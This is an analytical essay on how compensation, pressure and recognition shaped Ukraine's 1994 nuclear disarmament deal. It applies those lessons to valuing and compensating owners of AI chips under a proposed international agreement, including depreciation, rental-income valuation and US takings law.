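One reason to think payment helped secure Ukraine's cooperation is that Ukrainian politicians asked for it. According to UNITED24 Media's *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal for Peace*, 162 deputies signed a statement in April 1993 listing 13 preconditions for ratifying START I. The preconditions included compensation for the commercial value of the uranium, money for dismantling, and security assurances from Russia and the United States. Pifer lists compensation among the four matters the government wanted settled before it gave up the weapons. He also thinks the talks succeeded partly because the United States could provide money at key moments, but he does not claim that money alone was enough.

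Budjeryn puts more weight on recognition. She told Giacomo (2022), in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, that a major aim of Ukraine's claims was to rebuild its relationship with Russia on more equal terms. Lawfare's *Ukraine's Nuclear Moment*, a review of her book, similarly says officials wanted other governments to accept Ukraine as a rightful heir to part of the arsenal, and also wanted compensation and security pledges. Ukraine wanted those pledges to be strong. In Washington in July 1993, Tarasyuk proposed a treaty on security guarantees, but American officials firmly rejected it.

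Other accounts emphasise pressure. In April 1993 Kravchuk complained to Eduard Shevardnadze, the leader of Georgia, that Moscow and Washington together "have been twisting my arms painfully". The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* quotes the remark and treats payment for the uranium as one of a few limited incentives. Dubinin quotes Kravchuk as later saying that Ukraine had been "on the brink of an economic blockade and international isolation". Responsible Statecraft concludes from Budjeryn's book that Ukraine had no serious way to keep the weapons without becoming an outcast.

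Finally, the weapons were expensive and ageing. Shortly after independence, senior officers of the 43rd Rocket Army, which ran the missiles in Ukraine, spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials working out what an independent nuclear force would require. According to Pifer, they asked whether Ukraine could build its own system for controlling and launching the missiles, maintain the warheads, produce tritium, dispose of old material, and trust the warheads without a test site or Soviet test data. The officials concluded that this would cost billions of dollars, if not tens of billions, even though many of the weapons were nearing the end of their service life. Budjeryn adds that the missiles had ranges of 10,000 kilometres or more, so they were badly suited to deterring a neighbour. They could perhaps have threatened Vladivostok, on Russia's Pacific coast, but she did not think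 that threat was very credible.

Ukraine had also chosen to be a non-nuclear state before anyone offered it fuel. In July 1990, while Ukraine was still a Soviet republic, the Rada declared that the country would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons. In *The Disintegration of the USSR*, Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues (2025) discuss this background as part of a forum on Budjeryn's book. Polina Sinovets, who edited a collection on Ukraine's nuclear history, attributes the eventual decision to anti-nuclear feeling after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, outside pressure and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but does not list payment. The Belfer Center summary of Budjeryn's book also stresses the treaty's importance as a framework for dealing with the weapons of a state that no longer existed.

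Payment therefore cannot explain why Ukraine first aimed to give up nuclear weapons. It could still explain why Ukraine acted on that aim in 1994 and why it accepted the terms it did. Despite the 1990 declaration, Ukraine's agreement to disarm seemed far from certain in mid-1993, according to War on the Rocks.

### What changed in a year

If lack of payment had been the only obstacle, Ukraine should have agreed soon after Russia offered it. The table compares the terms offered at three points.

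| | January 1993 | September 1993, Massandra | January 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel for the strategic warheads | Russian offer | In the draft agreements | In the published annex |
| Debt relief for the tactical warheads | None | None in the drafts | Promise in Yeltsin's private letter |
| Security assurances | Russian offer, and American wording under discussion | Still under discussion | Wording in the Statement, to take effect later |
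| American part in the talks | Separate contacts with each side | Separate contacts and one three-way meeting | Full participant and signatory |
| Cash for Russia to start making fuel | None | None | $60 million advance |
| American money for dismantling | Promise that depended on the Rada approving the treaties | Promise that depended on Ukraine deactivating missiles | At least $175 million, in writing |
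| Wider relationship with Washington | Little sign of one | Talbott's proposals of May 1993 | Christopher's proposals of October 1993 and a visit by Clinton |

The offer of fuel and the substance of the security assurances hardly changed between the first and last columns of the table. Yeltsin had said in January 1993 that Russia was ready to guarantee Ukraine's security, and American officials had been discussing possible wording with Tarasyuk since the autumn of 1992. Pifer writes that the assurances in the Trilateral Statement differed little from what the Americans had described then. The weapons were as costly to keep in January 1993 as they were a year later, and the government had known this since the officers' review. Kravchuk was already complaining about pressure in April 1993.

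Comparing the dates therefore counts against any single-cause explanation, not just payment. A condition can be necessary and still have no visible effect until the others are in place. The failure of the Massandra agreement is also an ambiguous test of payment. Kravchuk's critics in Kyiv said he had given up too much for too little, which suggests they objected to the price as well as the principle. The agreement may have failed because fuel for the strategic warheads was too small a payment, not because payment did not matter.

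Vladimir Zhirinovsky's nationalist party did well in Russia's December 1993 election for the Duma, the new lower house of parliament, and this unsettled many Ukrainians. Pifer thinks the result made Ukraine more willing to give up its weapons, although it could have had the opposite effect. He argues that a more threatening Russia made good relations with the West more valuable, and that further delay put those relations at risk. This is plausible, but it is an American diplomat's interpretation, and he quotes no Ukrainian official who changed his mind because of the election.

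Pifer also thinks it "more than coincidental" that the final progress came after Secretary of State Christopher visited in October 1993 and described a relationship that went beyond nuclear weapons. But less than four weeks later the Rada passed its resolution with all the unacceptable conditions, so even if Christopher's promises had reassured the government, they had not yet reassured the deputies.

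These changes are hard to separate because most of them came from the United States taking part directly. It arranged the advance, proposed debt relief for the tactical warheads, drafted the written assurances and offered Kravchuk a presidential visit. It could also apply more pressure, since Ukraine now had more to lose in its relations with Washington. No one introduced the payment for the tactical warheads and the American signature separately, so there is no way to see what either would have done alone.

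Budjeryn argues that the fuel mattered to Ukraine partly because accepting compensation for the warheads implied that they were Ukraine's to give up, and that this was as important as the fuel itself. If she is right, the desire for payment can't be separated from the desire for recognition, because Ukraine saw the payment as a form of recognition. Russia had refused to recognise Ukrainian ownership of the warheads, but Ukraine could still interpret the fuel that way.

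### Signs that payment mattered

More than a third of the Rada's deputies asked for money in a statement in April 1993. The Rada itself demanded it in November and specified that it should cover the tactical warheads. These demands were public and came before the settlement, so they are better evidence than later recollections. They may still exaggerate what Ukraine needed. If the government and the Rada were quietly coordinating, as some Americans suspected, the deputies would have asked for more than they expected to get. Pifer asked a former senior Ukrainian official in 2019 whether there had been such coordination, but the official "deftly avoided" answering.

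The Rada limited what Kravchuk could agree to, even without coordination. In March 1993, Dubinin's Ukrainian counterpart warned him not to assume that the president could carry out everything he had signed. The Foreign Ministry had argued in a memorandum that February that Ukraine should give up both warheads and delivery systems, and the defence ministry and Kravchuk's staff largely agreed. The government kept quiet about the officers' discouraging review, perhaps because publishing it would have weakened Ukraine's bargaining position. Ministers who had already decided against keeping the weapons may have needed the payment mainly to get an agreement past the deputies.

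The most direct evidence is the Ukrainian negotiators' position in January 1994. According to Pifer, they were adamant that there could be no deal without compensation for the tactical warheads. Their statement alone does not prove much, since negotiators often say this about demands they would drop if pressed, but both governments acted as if the demand was serious. The Ukrainians let the Washington talks end without agreement while this point was open. Russia had refused in August 1993 to supply fuel for the tactical warheads, but in Washington it was ready to write off debt for them, provided that the promise stayed private.

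What happened a week later in the same negotiations is some evidence that pressure mattered. When Kravchuk hesitated at Boryspil airport, negotiators had already settled all the main financial terms except the size of the write-off for tactical warheads. By Pifer's account, Clinton persuaded him with warnings rather than more money.

### The vote of February 1994

On 3 February 1994 the Rada ratified START I and the Lisbon Protocol by 260 votes to 3. Eleven weeks earlier it had insisted on conditions that Washington and Moscow rejected. It was the same parliament, since elections were not until March, and the weapons had not become noticeably older or more expensive, so the change is hard to attribute to the cost of the arsenal. The obvious difference was the agreement the presidents had signed in between.

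That agreement met some of the deputies' November conditions much better than others. The published documents promised the fuel and the dismantling money, but they gave assurances rather than the guarantees the Rada had asked for. They did not recognise Ukrainian ownership or mention the tactical warheads, and they required Ukraine to give up all its strategic warheads instead of 42 per cent.

This makes the vote weaker evidence that the tactical payment secured Ukraine's cooperation. Officially, the deputies dropped their demand without knowing that Yeltsin had accepted it in his private letter. Kravchuk's officials had good reason to tell some of them and may well have done so, but no account of the vote confirms this. The vote fits better with the view that the deputies wanted an acceptable package and did not insist on every item.

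The White House welcomed the ratification as "unconditional". Dubinin, who dates the decision to 4 February, thought it was vague. He writes that the Rada withdrew its reservation about the clause on joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and authorised the government to exchange the documents of ratification. But it also told the government to work harder on agreements that would fulfil the November resolution, so the deputies had kept their demands, though no longer as a condition of START I.

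They also held back from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty that day. By the time a newly elected Rada voted to join, in November 1994, Ukraine had been receiving fuel for about seven months, American aid had increased and the final text of the security assurances was nearly ready. Kuchma was about to visit Washington, where officials had made clear that a favourable vote beforehand would improve the atmosphere. Ukraine thus faced much the same mix of payment, assurances and pressure as in January.

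### Payment after the signing

The shipments are a better test because they lasted more than two years, and the disputes that interrupted them can be compared with disputes that did not. In March 1994 Ukraine complained that it had received no fuel, and it announced further transfers only when the first delivery arrived. In May 1996 the unsettled debt relief threatened to stop the last trains. Kazakhstan also temporarily halted its missile shipments over compensation.

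Trains kept carrying nuclear weapons out of Ukraine while it quarrelled with Russia over Crimea, the status of Sevastopol and the Black Sea Fleet. In June 1994 the Rada agreed to debate a suspension over Crimea, but went no further. These disputes seem to have affected the removal of the weapons less than a late shipment of fuel did, even though they concerned Ukrainian territory. Pifer also notes that the two countries carried out the exchange despite sharp tensions over other questions.

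The comparison is imperfect because a leak about the train schedule and a threat to Ukraine's gas supply also contributed to the first stoppage. Still, it suggests that Ukraine treated the warheads and the payment as a single exchange, largely separate from its other grievances. Payment had a clearer effect on whether Ukraine kept its promise than on whether it made the promise.

### Four accounts

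Pifer, Dubinin and Kostenko took part in the negotiations or the diplomacy around them, and each one's account favors his own approach. Pifer, an American diplomat, thinks that American participation corrected an imbalance between Ukraine and Russia and made a solution possible. Dubinin, who led the talks for Russia, thinks he had already solved nearly everything in Kyiv in August 1993. Kostenko, who led the Ukrainian delegation that held back from Dubinin's offer, wrote a history of the disarmament in 2020, which The Strategy Bridge describes as a robust argument that Ukraine could have secured a better deal.

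Dubinin's version would make payment the main explanation, because the Kyiv drafts exchanged all the warheads for fuel with hardly any American involvement. But the reaction to Massandra put an end to those drafts, and he says little about why. At the end of his memoir, he considers what finally persuaded Ukraine and does not mention the fuel. He recalls asking James Collins, a former US ambassador to Russia, whether the Americans had offered Ukraine anything extra at Budapest in December 1994. Collins said they had not. The two men agreed that Ukrainian leaders had seen that joining the treaty as a non-nuclear state would win them approval worldwide, and that resisting would serve them less well. They were discussing only the last step, but Dubinin credited international opinion even though he had designed the payment.

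Kostenko's claim is harder to assess. Ukraine got more in January 1994 than he had been offered at Irpin, which supports him to some extent. But a better deal would have been possible only if Russia had been willing to pay more or the United States had been willing to give a binding guarantee, and both the Bush and Clinton administrations had ruled out the guarantee. Kostenko seems to have been confident that Ukraine could resist. On the drive to the airport in January 1993, he told Dubinin that the Americans had tried to apply pressure and that "we put them in their place".

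Budjeryn did not take part in the negotiations and used archives and interviews from several countries. Like Pifer, she calls the result a fair deal, but she gives much more attention to Ukraine's wish for equal treatment. She found very few Ukrainians who wanted to keep the weapons as a deterrent, so she rejects the accusation that Ukraine was merely haggling over weapons it meant to keep. In her view, Clinton's mixture of inducements and threats worked better than George H. W. Bush's threats alone.

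Budjeryn and Pifer disagree about how much control Ukraine had over the weapons. Budjeryn writes that Kravchuk asked specialists for a "blocking button" to veto a launch, but that they could not make one work, so his veto depended on the Ukrainian missile commander choosing to consult him. She also suggests that a Russian defence ministry directorate controlled the stored warheads. Pifer replies that retired Russian officers told him in 2008 and 2019 that only Ukrainians had held them. If Pifer is right, Ukraine had a good deal more bargaining power, because Russia could not have removed the warheads without Ukrainian consent.

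### Did paying reward delay?

One objection to such payments is that they encourage governments to hold out, and Ukraine's experience gives this some support. By waiting from January 1993 to January 1994, Ukraine obtained a promise of debt relief for the tactical warheads. Officials soon valued the relief at $400 million to $520 million, or 54 to 70 per cent of the $740 million estimate for the fuel. Belarus joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 without holding out, and it is not clear that Russia ever paid it anything.

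The United States may have unintentionally led Ukraine to demand more for giving up its nuclear weapons. In 1993 the intelligence adviser in the State Department office for the former Soviet states kept a sign on his desk that read "It's the nukes, stupid". Pifer writes that this preoccupation may have made some Ukrainians see the weapons as a more valuable bargaining chip. Officials in Kyiv could see that the arsenal had won them Washington's attention, and they had little reason to think that attention would continue once the weapons were gone.

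Pifer emphasizes American attention more than payment. If Ukraine held on to the weapons because they were its only claim on American interest, refusing to pay for the uranium would not have helped. After a policy review in the spring of 1993, the Clinton administration responded by discussing economic and political relations as well, but it still made progress on them depend on the nuclear question. This gave Ukraine a reason to expect something from the United States after disarmament, though the arsenal was still its means of getting it.

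Only part of what Ukraine was offered grew with time. The amount of fuel depended on the uranium in the warheads, which Ukraine could not increase by waiting. The rest of the offer grew, including the debt relief, the American aid and the political attention. Delay seems to have had less effect on compensation tied to a measurable quantity than on the parts of the deal that depended on political judgement.

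Delay also hurt Ukraine, which went without the fuel for another year, including a winter of rationed heat and light, and risked the isolation that Kravchuk feared. The debt relief was also smaller than promised, if Russia credited only $200 million in the end. Some of the delay was probably not a tactic, because Ukraine was a new state with little information about the weapons and needed time to learn what it had. According to Budjeryn, Kravchuk and his foreign minister could only take notes at their first meeting with James Baker, then the US secretary of state, and had to ask their scientists and officers how to reply.

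Both Russia and the United States worried about setting a precedent. Russia hid the payment for tactical warheads from the other former republics, and Baker at first resisted giving Ukraine security assurances because he expected many similar requests. His advisers addressed his concern by repeating commitments the United States had already made to others, which limited both the precedent and what Ukraine received.

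### The Budapest Memorandum

The United States, Russia and Britain gave Ukraine the promised assurances on 5 December 1994 in the Budapest Memorandum, and France and China gave theirs separately. The memorandum repeated the four commitments from the Trilateral Statement almost unchanged. It also added a promise that was very important to Kyiv, to consult if a question arose about these commitments. It set no penalty for a breach and did not require anyone to defend Ukraine. Ukraine nevertheless published it in a collection of its international treaties.

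Budjeryn says the Ukrainian negotiators wanted a binding treaty, or at least a statement of what would happen to a country that broke its commitments, and knew they had obtained neither. But she found no widespread fear in Kyiv in the early 1990s that Russia would start a major war, which may help explain why Ukraine accepted a document whose value was largely political.

The payment was much more durable than the security assurances. Ukraine could count fuel assemblies and debt credits as it received them, and Russia could not take back fuel that a reactor had already burned. The assurances had to hold for as long as Ukraine bordered Russia. Ukraine could not collect them in instalments, and by June 1996 it had no warheads left to withhold if they were broken.

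In an anniversary commentary published on 13 January 2014, Pifer called the Trilateral Statement a "win-win-win" outcome (Brookings 2014). He found it curious that Ukraine had never invoked the Budapest Memorandum, even during its 2003 dispute with Russia over Tuzla, an island near Crimea, or in 2013, when Russia used trade sanctions to discourage Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union. The sanctions were arguably the kind of economic coercion that Russia had promised to avoid.

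Less than two months later, Russian troops were taking over Crimea. The consultation clause led to a meeting in Paris on 5 March 2014, which the American and British foreign ministers attended. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, was in the city but stayed away. The Americans and British issued a statement supporting Ukraine's sovereignty, and Budjeryn says that was all the clause produced. Russia also instigated fighting in the Donbas region of eastern Ukraine that year, and in February 2022 it invaded the country on a much larger scale.

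Budjeryn blames the other two signatories more for making so little use of the document than for signing a weak one. The United States had given Ukraine more than $2 billion in military aid by April 2022, but it did not present this aid as fulfilling a 1994 promise. She thinks it should have, partly to show other governments that a country that gives up nuclear weapons will not be abandoned.

### Judging the bargain since the invasion

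Ukrainian officials now judge the bargain mainly by the assurances. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or membership of an alliance, and that it knew of no effective alliance except NATO. He then had to reassure Ukraine's partners that it was not planning to build nuclear weapons. That December the Foreign Ministry called the memorandum "a monument to short-sightedness in strategic security decision-making", according to The Kyiv Independent's *30 years ago today, Ukraine traded nuclear arms for security assurances* (2024). A year later the foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Ukraine would not accept "empty pledges" again in a peace settlement, according to Polskie Radio's *31 years ago Ukraine gave up its nuclear arsenal* (2025).

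None of these statements includes a complaint about the fuel. This fits the record of deliveries, but it also shows how small a part of the bargain the uranium now seems. According to Budjeryn, the popular view in Ukraine is that the country gave up the world's third largest arsenal for nothing, which she considers incorrect but understandable. Ukraine also handed some strategic bombers to Russia in return for debt relief, and Polskie Radio reports that Russia now uses some of them in air strikes on Ukrainian cities.

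Outside experts disagree about whether Ukraine should have given up the weapons. Anton Liagusha, a historian at the Kyiv School of Economics, told The Kyiv Independent that disarming was a mistake and that Ukraine had acted under enormous pressure. Fabian Hoffmann, a defence researcher at the University of Oslo, argued that Ukraine would have spent large sums guarding weapons it could not use. Liviu Horovitz of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs said that Ukraine would have had to defy all the Western powers to keep them, but thought a nuclear arsenal could have helped it against a full-scale invasion. They disagree partly because Hoffmann describes the choice the government faced in 1994, while Liagusha judges that choice by what Russia did later.

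Pifer, one of the American participants, still defended the decision in 2025. He argues that if Ukraine had kept the weapons, it would have lost its partnerships with the United States and NATO and Western support for cheap international loans, and that it lacked the industry to maintain a deterrent in any case. But he accepts that officials in Washington and Kyiv failed to foresee what Russia would do in 2014 and 2022. If Kyiv had seriously believed that Russia might one day invade, he writes, the process "could well have turned out differently". A better price for the uranium would have done little to ease that fear.

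## How could owners of AI chips be compensated?

Some researchers want an international agreement that would gather advanced AI chips into monitored facilities, so that no one could secretly use them to build a dangerously capable AI system. The chips' owners would be somewhat like Ukraine, giving up control of something valuable for everyone's security. The most detailed proposal has a few sentences on paying them and gives no price.

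### The draft agreement

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote a complete example of a treaty to restrict AI development. MIRI is a non-profit whose researchers think that an AI much more capable than people would probably destroy humanity. Its *Summary* (2026) presents the text as an example, not a finished proposal. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned the training of AI systems above a set amount of computation and restricted research into better algorithms and chips.

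The draft measures computing power in units of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Anyone with more than 16 H100s or the equivalent would have to keep them in a facility declared to an international technical body and open to inspectors. Countries would have 120 days to find and move these clusters. The chips could still run existing AI systems, such as current versions of ChatGPT.

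Governments would not have to take ownership of the chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they were if inspectors could secure them. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would move to shared facilities, and their owners would use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think remote use is too much to ask, because cloud computing customers already work this way. The online notes on chip consolidation for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe a very similar treaty and make the same argument, but do not discuss payment.

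Scher and colleagues discuss payment in an appendix on finding chips. Governments could buy the chips, or owners could keep control of them in monitored facilities, perhaps with subsidised electricity as an incentive. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody could repair them for secret use. Elsewhere in the draft, they note that the US government could seize chips through eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes, if it paid appropriate compensation. The draft doesn't include a pricing formula or an estimate of the total cost.

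The draft cites many arms control precedents, including START I, but not the Ukrainian uranium deal. It mentions the Nunn-Lugar programme once, in a footnote about a centre that employed former Soviet weapons scientists.

Scher and colleagues see compensation mainly as a way to get small owners to come forward. They rate it very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, but they do not list it as a domestic tool for clusters of 10,000 or more. Leaving out the largest clusters makes sense for finding chips, because a huge data centre is hard to hide. But large data centres hold most of the chips, and therefore most of the money at stake.

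*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, keep a registry of chip serial numbers and owners. The bureau would recall randomly chosen chips for inspection and could lend owners replacements from a reserve stock in the meantime. The loans would, in a small way, compensate owners in kind for temporarily losing a chip. In a payment scheme, the registry would also show whom to pay and make it harder for two people to claim money for the same chip.

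A government would have fewer owners to compensate if small buyers used cloud services instead of buying chips, though more of the owners' customers might lose access to computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests steering small buyers towards cloud services because selling chips to many of them would make the chips much harder to consolidate later.

### Who would have to be paid?

Ukraine negotiated for all the warheads on its territory, but several parties can have an interest in the same AI chip. Cloud companies own many chips and rent them to others. AI developers own some of the chips they use and rent the rest. Universities, armed forces and intelligence agencies also have chips, and Scher and colleagues expect some military and intelligence agencies would not want theirs monitored.

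Lenders have an interest too. Data & Society (2026) reports that loans to data centres are secured on their chips, whose rental and resale values fluctuate. Suppose a cloud company owes $20,000 on a chip and the government buys the chip for its full value of $18,750. The lender would take the whole payment and the company would still owe $1,250. An AI developer that had been renting the chip would lose that computing power, and would get no compensation unless its contract with the cloud company covered the loss.

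Smuggled chips are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Their holders have a weak claim to compensation, and paying them would reward smuggling. But if they expected confiscation, they would have a strong reason to keep the chips hidden. A government that cared mostly about finding chips might pay the holders anyway, at a lower price and without asking where the chips came from.

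### The sums involved

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. Ukraine's compensation in reactor fuel, estimated at $740 million, would buy about 24,000 H100s at that price. American prices have a little more than doubled since 1994, so the fuel was worth around $1.6 billion in today's money. That would buy about 51,000 H100s, which is fewer chips than a single large data centre can have.

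A data centre is worth much more than its chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5 per cent of its total value. These figures imply a total value of roughly $10 billion, about six times the inflation-adjusted value of Ukraine's fuel. For comparison, 100,000 H100s use about 70 megawatts at full power, not counting cooling and other equipment.

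The smuggled H100s would be worth between $3.1 billion and $31 billion at the 2025 price. Buying back the smuggled chips alone could therefore cost several times as much as Russia's uranium payment to Ukraine. Buying every large data centre would cost far more, and the draft avoids that cost by letting owners keep and use their chips.

### Three ways to value a chip

An official pricing an H100 could start from the cost of a new one, the original price less wear and age, or the income the chip could still earn. The H100 is no longer a new model, but it is a convenient example because the draft measures other chips against it.

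The simplest method would be to pay owners the replacement price. At the 2025 price, an owner who lost an H100 would need $31,250 to buy another. That amount would overcompensate an owner whose chip was old, unless used chips were unavailable and the owner had to buy a new one.

Depreciation adjusts the purchase price for a chip's age. Scher and colleagues write that AI chips typically last only a few years. If an owner paid $31,250 two years ago for a chip with a useful life of five years, three-fifths of the price remains, or $18,750. With a useful life of four years, only $15,625 would remain. The owner's accountants choose the useful life, so an owner expecting compensation would prefer a long one.

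The income method values a chip at what a buyer would pay for its future rent. The rent and costs here are assumed for illustration. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour, has a customer 70 per cent of the time and will last three more years. It would earn about $12,260 a year. An H100 draws 700 watts, so running it continuously at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $600 a year. If all running costs, including electricity, cooling, space, staff and repairs, come to $3,000 a year, the owner keeps about $9,260 a year.

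Money that arrives later is worth less, so the calculation discounts each year's income. If R is the net income per year and d is the discount rate, then over three years:

Value = R/(1 + d) + R/(1 + d)² + R/(1 + d)³

At a 10 per cent discount rate, the chip is worth about $23,000. But rents usually fall as better chips come out. If the rent fell by 20 per cent a year and costs stayed the same, the chip would be worth about $17,700.

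| Method | Value of one H100 | Value of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement at the 2025 price | $31,250 | $3.1 billion |
| Purchase price less two years of a five-year life | $18,750 | $1.9 billion |
| Three years of net rent, steady at $2 an hour | $23,000 | $2.3 billion |
| Three years of net rent, falling by 20 per cent a year | $17,700 | $1.8 billion |

For a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the highest and lowest values in the table differ by about $1.4 billion, nearly twice the estimate for all of Ukraine's fuel. The income method's result also depends heavily on the rent. The chip would be worth about $7,800 at a steady $1 an hour and about $38,300 at $3, which is more than a new one cost in 2025.

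Electricity is worth much less. Free power for the chip itself would save its owner about $600 a year, or $1,500 over three years after discounting. The subsidised electricity in the draft might therefore persuade an owner to move a chip that would keep working, but it would fall far short of compensating them for one that had to be switched off.

The parties could agree on what they were valuing more easily with chips than with warheads. Only Russia knew how much uranium the average warhead contained, whereas the performance of an H100 is public and an inspector can read its serial number. The parties would still argue about the chips' future rents, which neither side knows.

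### How an agreement would change the price

The agreement would itself change the value of chips. If companies could no longer train the largest AI systems, much of the demand for chips would disappear, and owners of chips bought for training would compete for other work. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce AI agreements, describes a regime that would normally refuse transfers of chips to anyone outside it. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes regulations that would require companies to get government permission to resell their chips. Both rules would leave owners with fewer possible buyers.

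Other parts of the MIRI draft would push prices up. They would restrict the design of more powerful or efficient chips and allow limits on annual chip production. An H100 loses value largely because better chips replace it, so it could stay useful for longer if they never arrived.

These effects could easily outweigh the differences between the valuation methods. If the H100 in the example stayed in use for six more years at a steady $2 an hour, it would be worth about $40,300. If the ban on training also halved the rent to $1, the chip would be worth about $13,600. Nobody can say in advance which effect would be stronger, because that depends on how much demand would remain for running existing AI systems.

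A treaty would therefore need to set a valuation date. Prices on the day before the agreement took effect would already reflect what buyers expected from it, so an average over some months before the negotiations began would be fairer to owners. A government would also need a cut-off date for ownership. Otherwise, if it paid the new-chip price for used chips, traders could buy used H100s at $18,750 and sell them to the government at $31,250. A registry set up before the negotiations would help with both dates.

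Compensating chip owners would be more complicated than compensating Ukraine, because the governments deciding how much to pay for the chips would also set the rules that determined their value. Giving up the warheads did not change what reactor fuel was worth to Ukraine's power stations.

### Moving, switching off and destroying chips

An owner who has to move a cluster but can keep using it loses income during the move. Under the assumptions of the steady-rent example, two idle months would cost about $1,500 per chip, plus the cost of transport and installation. The move might take longer because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, governments may first have to build more space in the receiving facilities.

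A long interruption takes a much larger share of a chip's value than of a data centre's. In the Carnegie Endowment's example, a year's delay reduces a data centre's value by just over 5 per cent, presumably because most of the income is delayed rather than lost. A chip with three useful years left permanently loses one of them. In the steady-rent example, an idle first year would reduce the chip's value by $8,400, or more than a third.

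Owners of large data centres could lose money even if they did not have to move anything. The draft would let inspectors limit the speed of connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished system. A company that had paid for a fast network to train large systems would lose most of the network's benefit. Payment based only on the number of chips would not cover this loss.

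The draft would require owners to switch off their chips if inspectors could not otherwise be sure that nobody was misusing them. Such a shutdown could last for years. Scher and colleagues expect that reliable monitoring devices inside chips would take another two to five years to develop, and perhaps one or two more to fit to existing chips. Most current chips would be obsolete by then, unless the restrictions on new designs kept them competitive. An owner could therefore keep a chip but lose almost all its value, so compensation for a long shutdown should be close to the price of buying the chip.

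Owners could not use their chips again after they were destroyed. Under the draft, they also could not sell parts from destroyed chips without permission, so they would not normally get any scrap value. Payment would therefore have to cover a chip's whole remaining value, which would be small if the chip was already broken.

Under the draft, owners could also lose chips in cases where payment would be awkward. The coalition could require a country that broke the agreement to give up AI hardware. A country that withdrew would have to send its covered clusters to an approved location abroad or make them permanently unusable. Paying the country would reward it for leaving, but if nobody paid, private companies would lose their chips because of their government's decision. The agreement could require the withdrawing government to compensate its companies, although the coalition could hardly enforce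 that.

### When does US law require payment?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Just compensation usually means the property's market value when the government takes it. Courts generally disregard changes in value caused by the public project. This would help chip owners if news of the treaty had already pushed prices down.

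The Supreme Court applied this protection to movable goods in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015). A programme meant to keep raisin prices stable required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in one year, to a committee run under government authority. The court held that physically taking goods requires compensation just as taking land does, even if the owner might receive a share of the proceeds if the goods were sold. The government had argued that this possibility was one reason it owed the growers nothing.

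If the US government took ownership of chips and put them in its own facility, it would be in much the same position. It would almost certainly have to pay for them, and a promise to share future rental income would probably not be enough. If a company kept ownership and moved its chips to a facility run by another private firm, it would have a weaker claim to compensation, because the government would not have the chips.

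The court also accepted in Horne that the government might not have to compensate growers for a limit on production, even if it cost them as much as giving up their raisins. When a rule restricts what owners may do with their property, courts usually weigh how much the rule costs them, whether it upsets the reasonable expectations behind their investment, and what kind of government action it is. This test comes from a 1978 case about a proposed office tower above Grand Central Terminal in New York. Owners often lose under it, particularly in heavily regulated industries.

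A wartime case is closer to a chip shutdown. In 1942, the US government ordered gold mines to close because it wanted their workers and equipment for more important mining. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that they were not entitled to compensation because the government had neither taken over the mines nor used them. A company whose chips stood idle under a treaty could also be denied compensation, even if it lost as much as a company whose chips the government had bought.

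The US government may not have to pay for property it destroys in an emergency. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused compensation for oil depots in Manila that the US Army had blown up to keep them from advancing Japanese forces. A planned programme to destroy chips over two years would look much less like an emergency, so owners would have a better case for compensation.

Owners could also seek compensation for monitoring. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken property by making farms admit union organisers, although it said that ordinary safety inspections attached to a licence would generally not be takings. Companies might also object to disclosing secrets. The AI company xAI challenged a California law requiring developers to publish information about their training data, and Lawfare reports that the company called the required disclosures an uncompensated taking. The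 MIRI draft would give inspectors access to training code and data, so a similar claim would be likely.

These rules could encourage a government to choose the cheapest legal method instead of the one fairest to owners or easiest to verify. If it bought chips and ran them for permitted work, it would have to pay their market value. If it let the owners keep the chips but banned their use, it might owe nothing. But owners who expected no compensation would have more reason to hide their chips and oppose the treaty, so it might make sense for Congress to pay them even where the Constitution did not require it.

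### Paying only for permitted uses

The 1994 deal compensated Ukraine only for the warheads' value as fuel. A chip treaty could likewise pay owners for what their chips could earn from permitted work, such as running existing AI systems, but not for the extra value the chips had for training more powerful ones. This is an inference from Ukraine's experience and not part of the draft by Scher and colleagues, who do not consider the terms of the 1994 deal.

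Suppose the H100 in the example could rent for $2 an hour if companies could use it for any kind of training, but only $1.50 if they were limited to permitted work. Assuming three years of steady rent, the restriction would reduce the chip's value from about $23,000 to $15,400, and the owner would lose the $7,600 difference.

This would work only if permitted uses had a market price that nobody could easily manipulate. Reactor fuel already had its own market, but a chip does much the same calculations for permitted and forbidden work, so its market price reflects both. A price for permitted work alone would appear only after the ban, when chips once used for training had flooded that market. Payment based on this price would leave owners with a larger loss than the ban on training alone would justify.

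US law might not allow it either. If the government took the chips while large-scale training was still legal, their market value would include their value for training. The government would have a better argument for the lower price if it had banned training some time earlier, but a court might see the ban and the purchase as parts of one project. This method is therefore safer for voluntary sales than for compulsory ones.

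### Paying in computing time

Just as Ukraine took fuel instead of cash, the owner of a small cluster could receive computing time in a monitored data centre. An H100 that is busy 70 per cent of the time for three years provides about 18,400 hours of work, so a government could take the chip and give its owner that many hours on a similar one.

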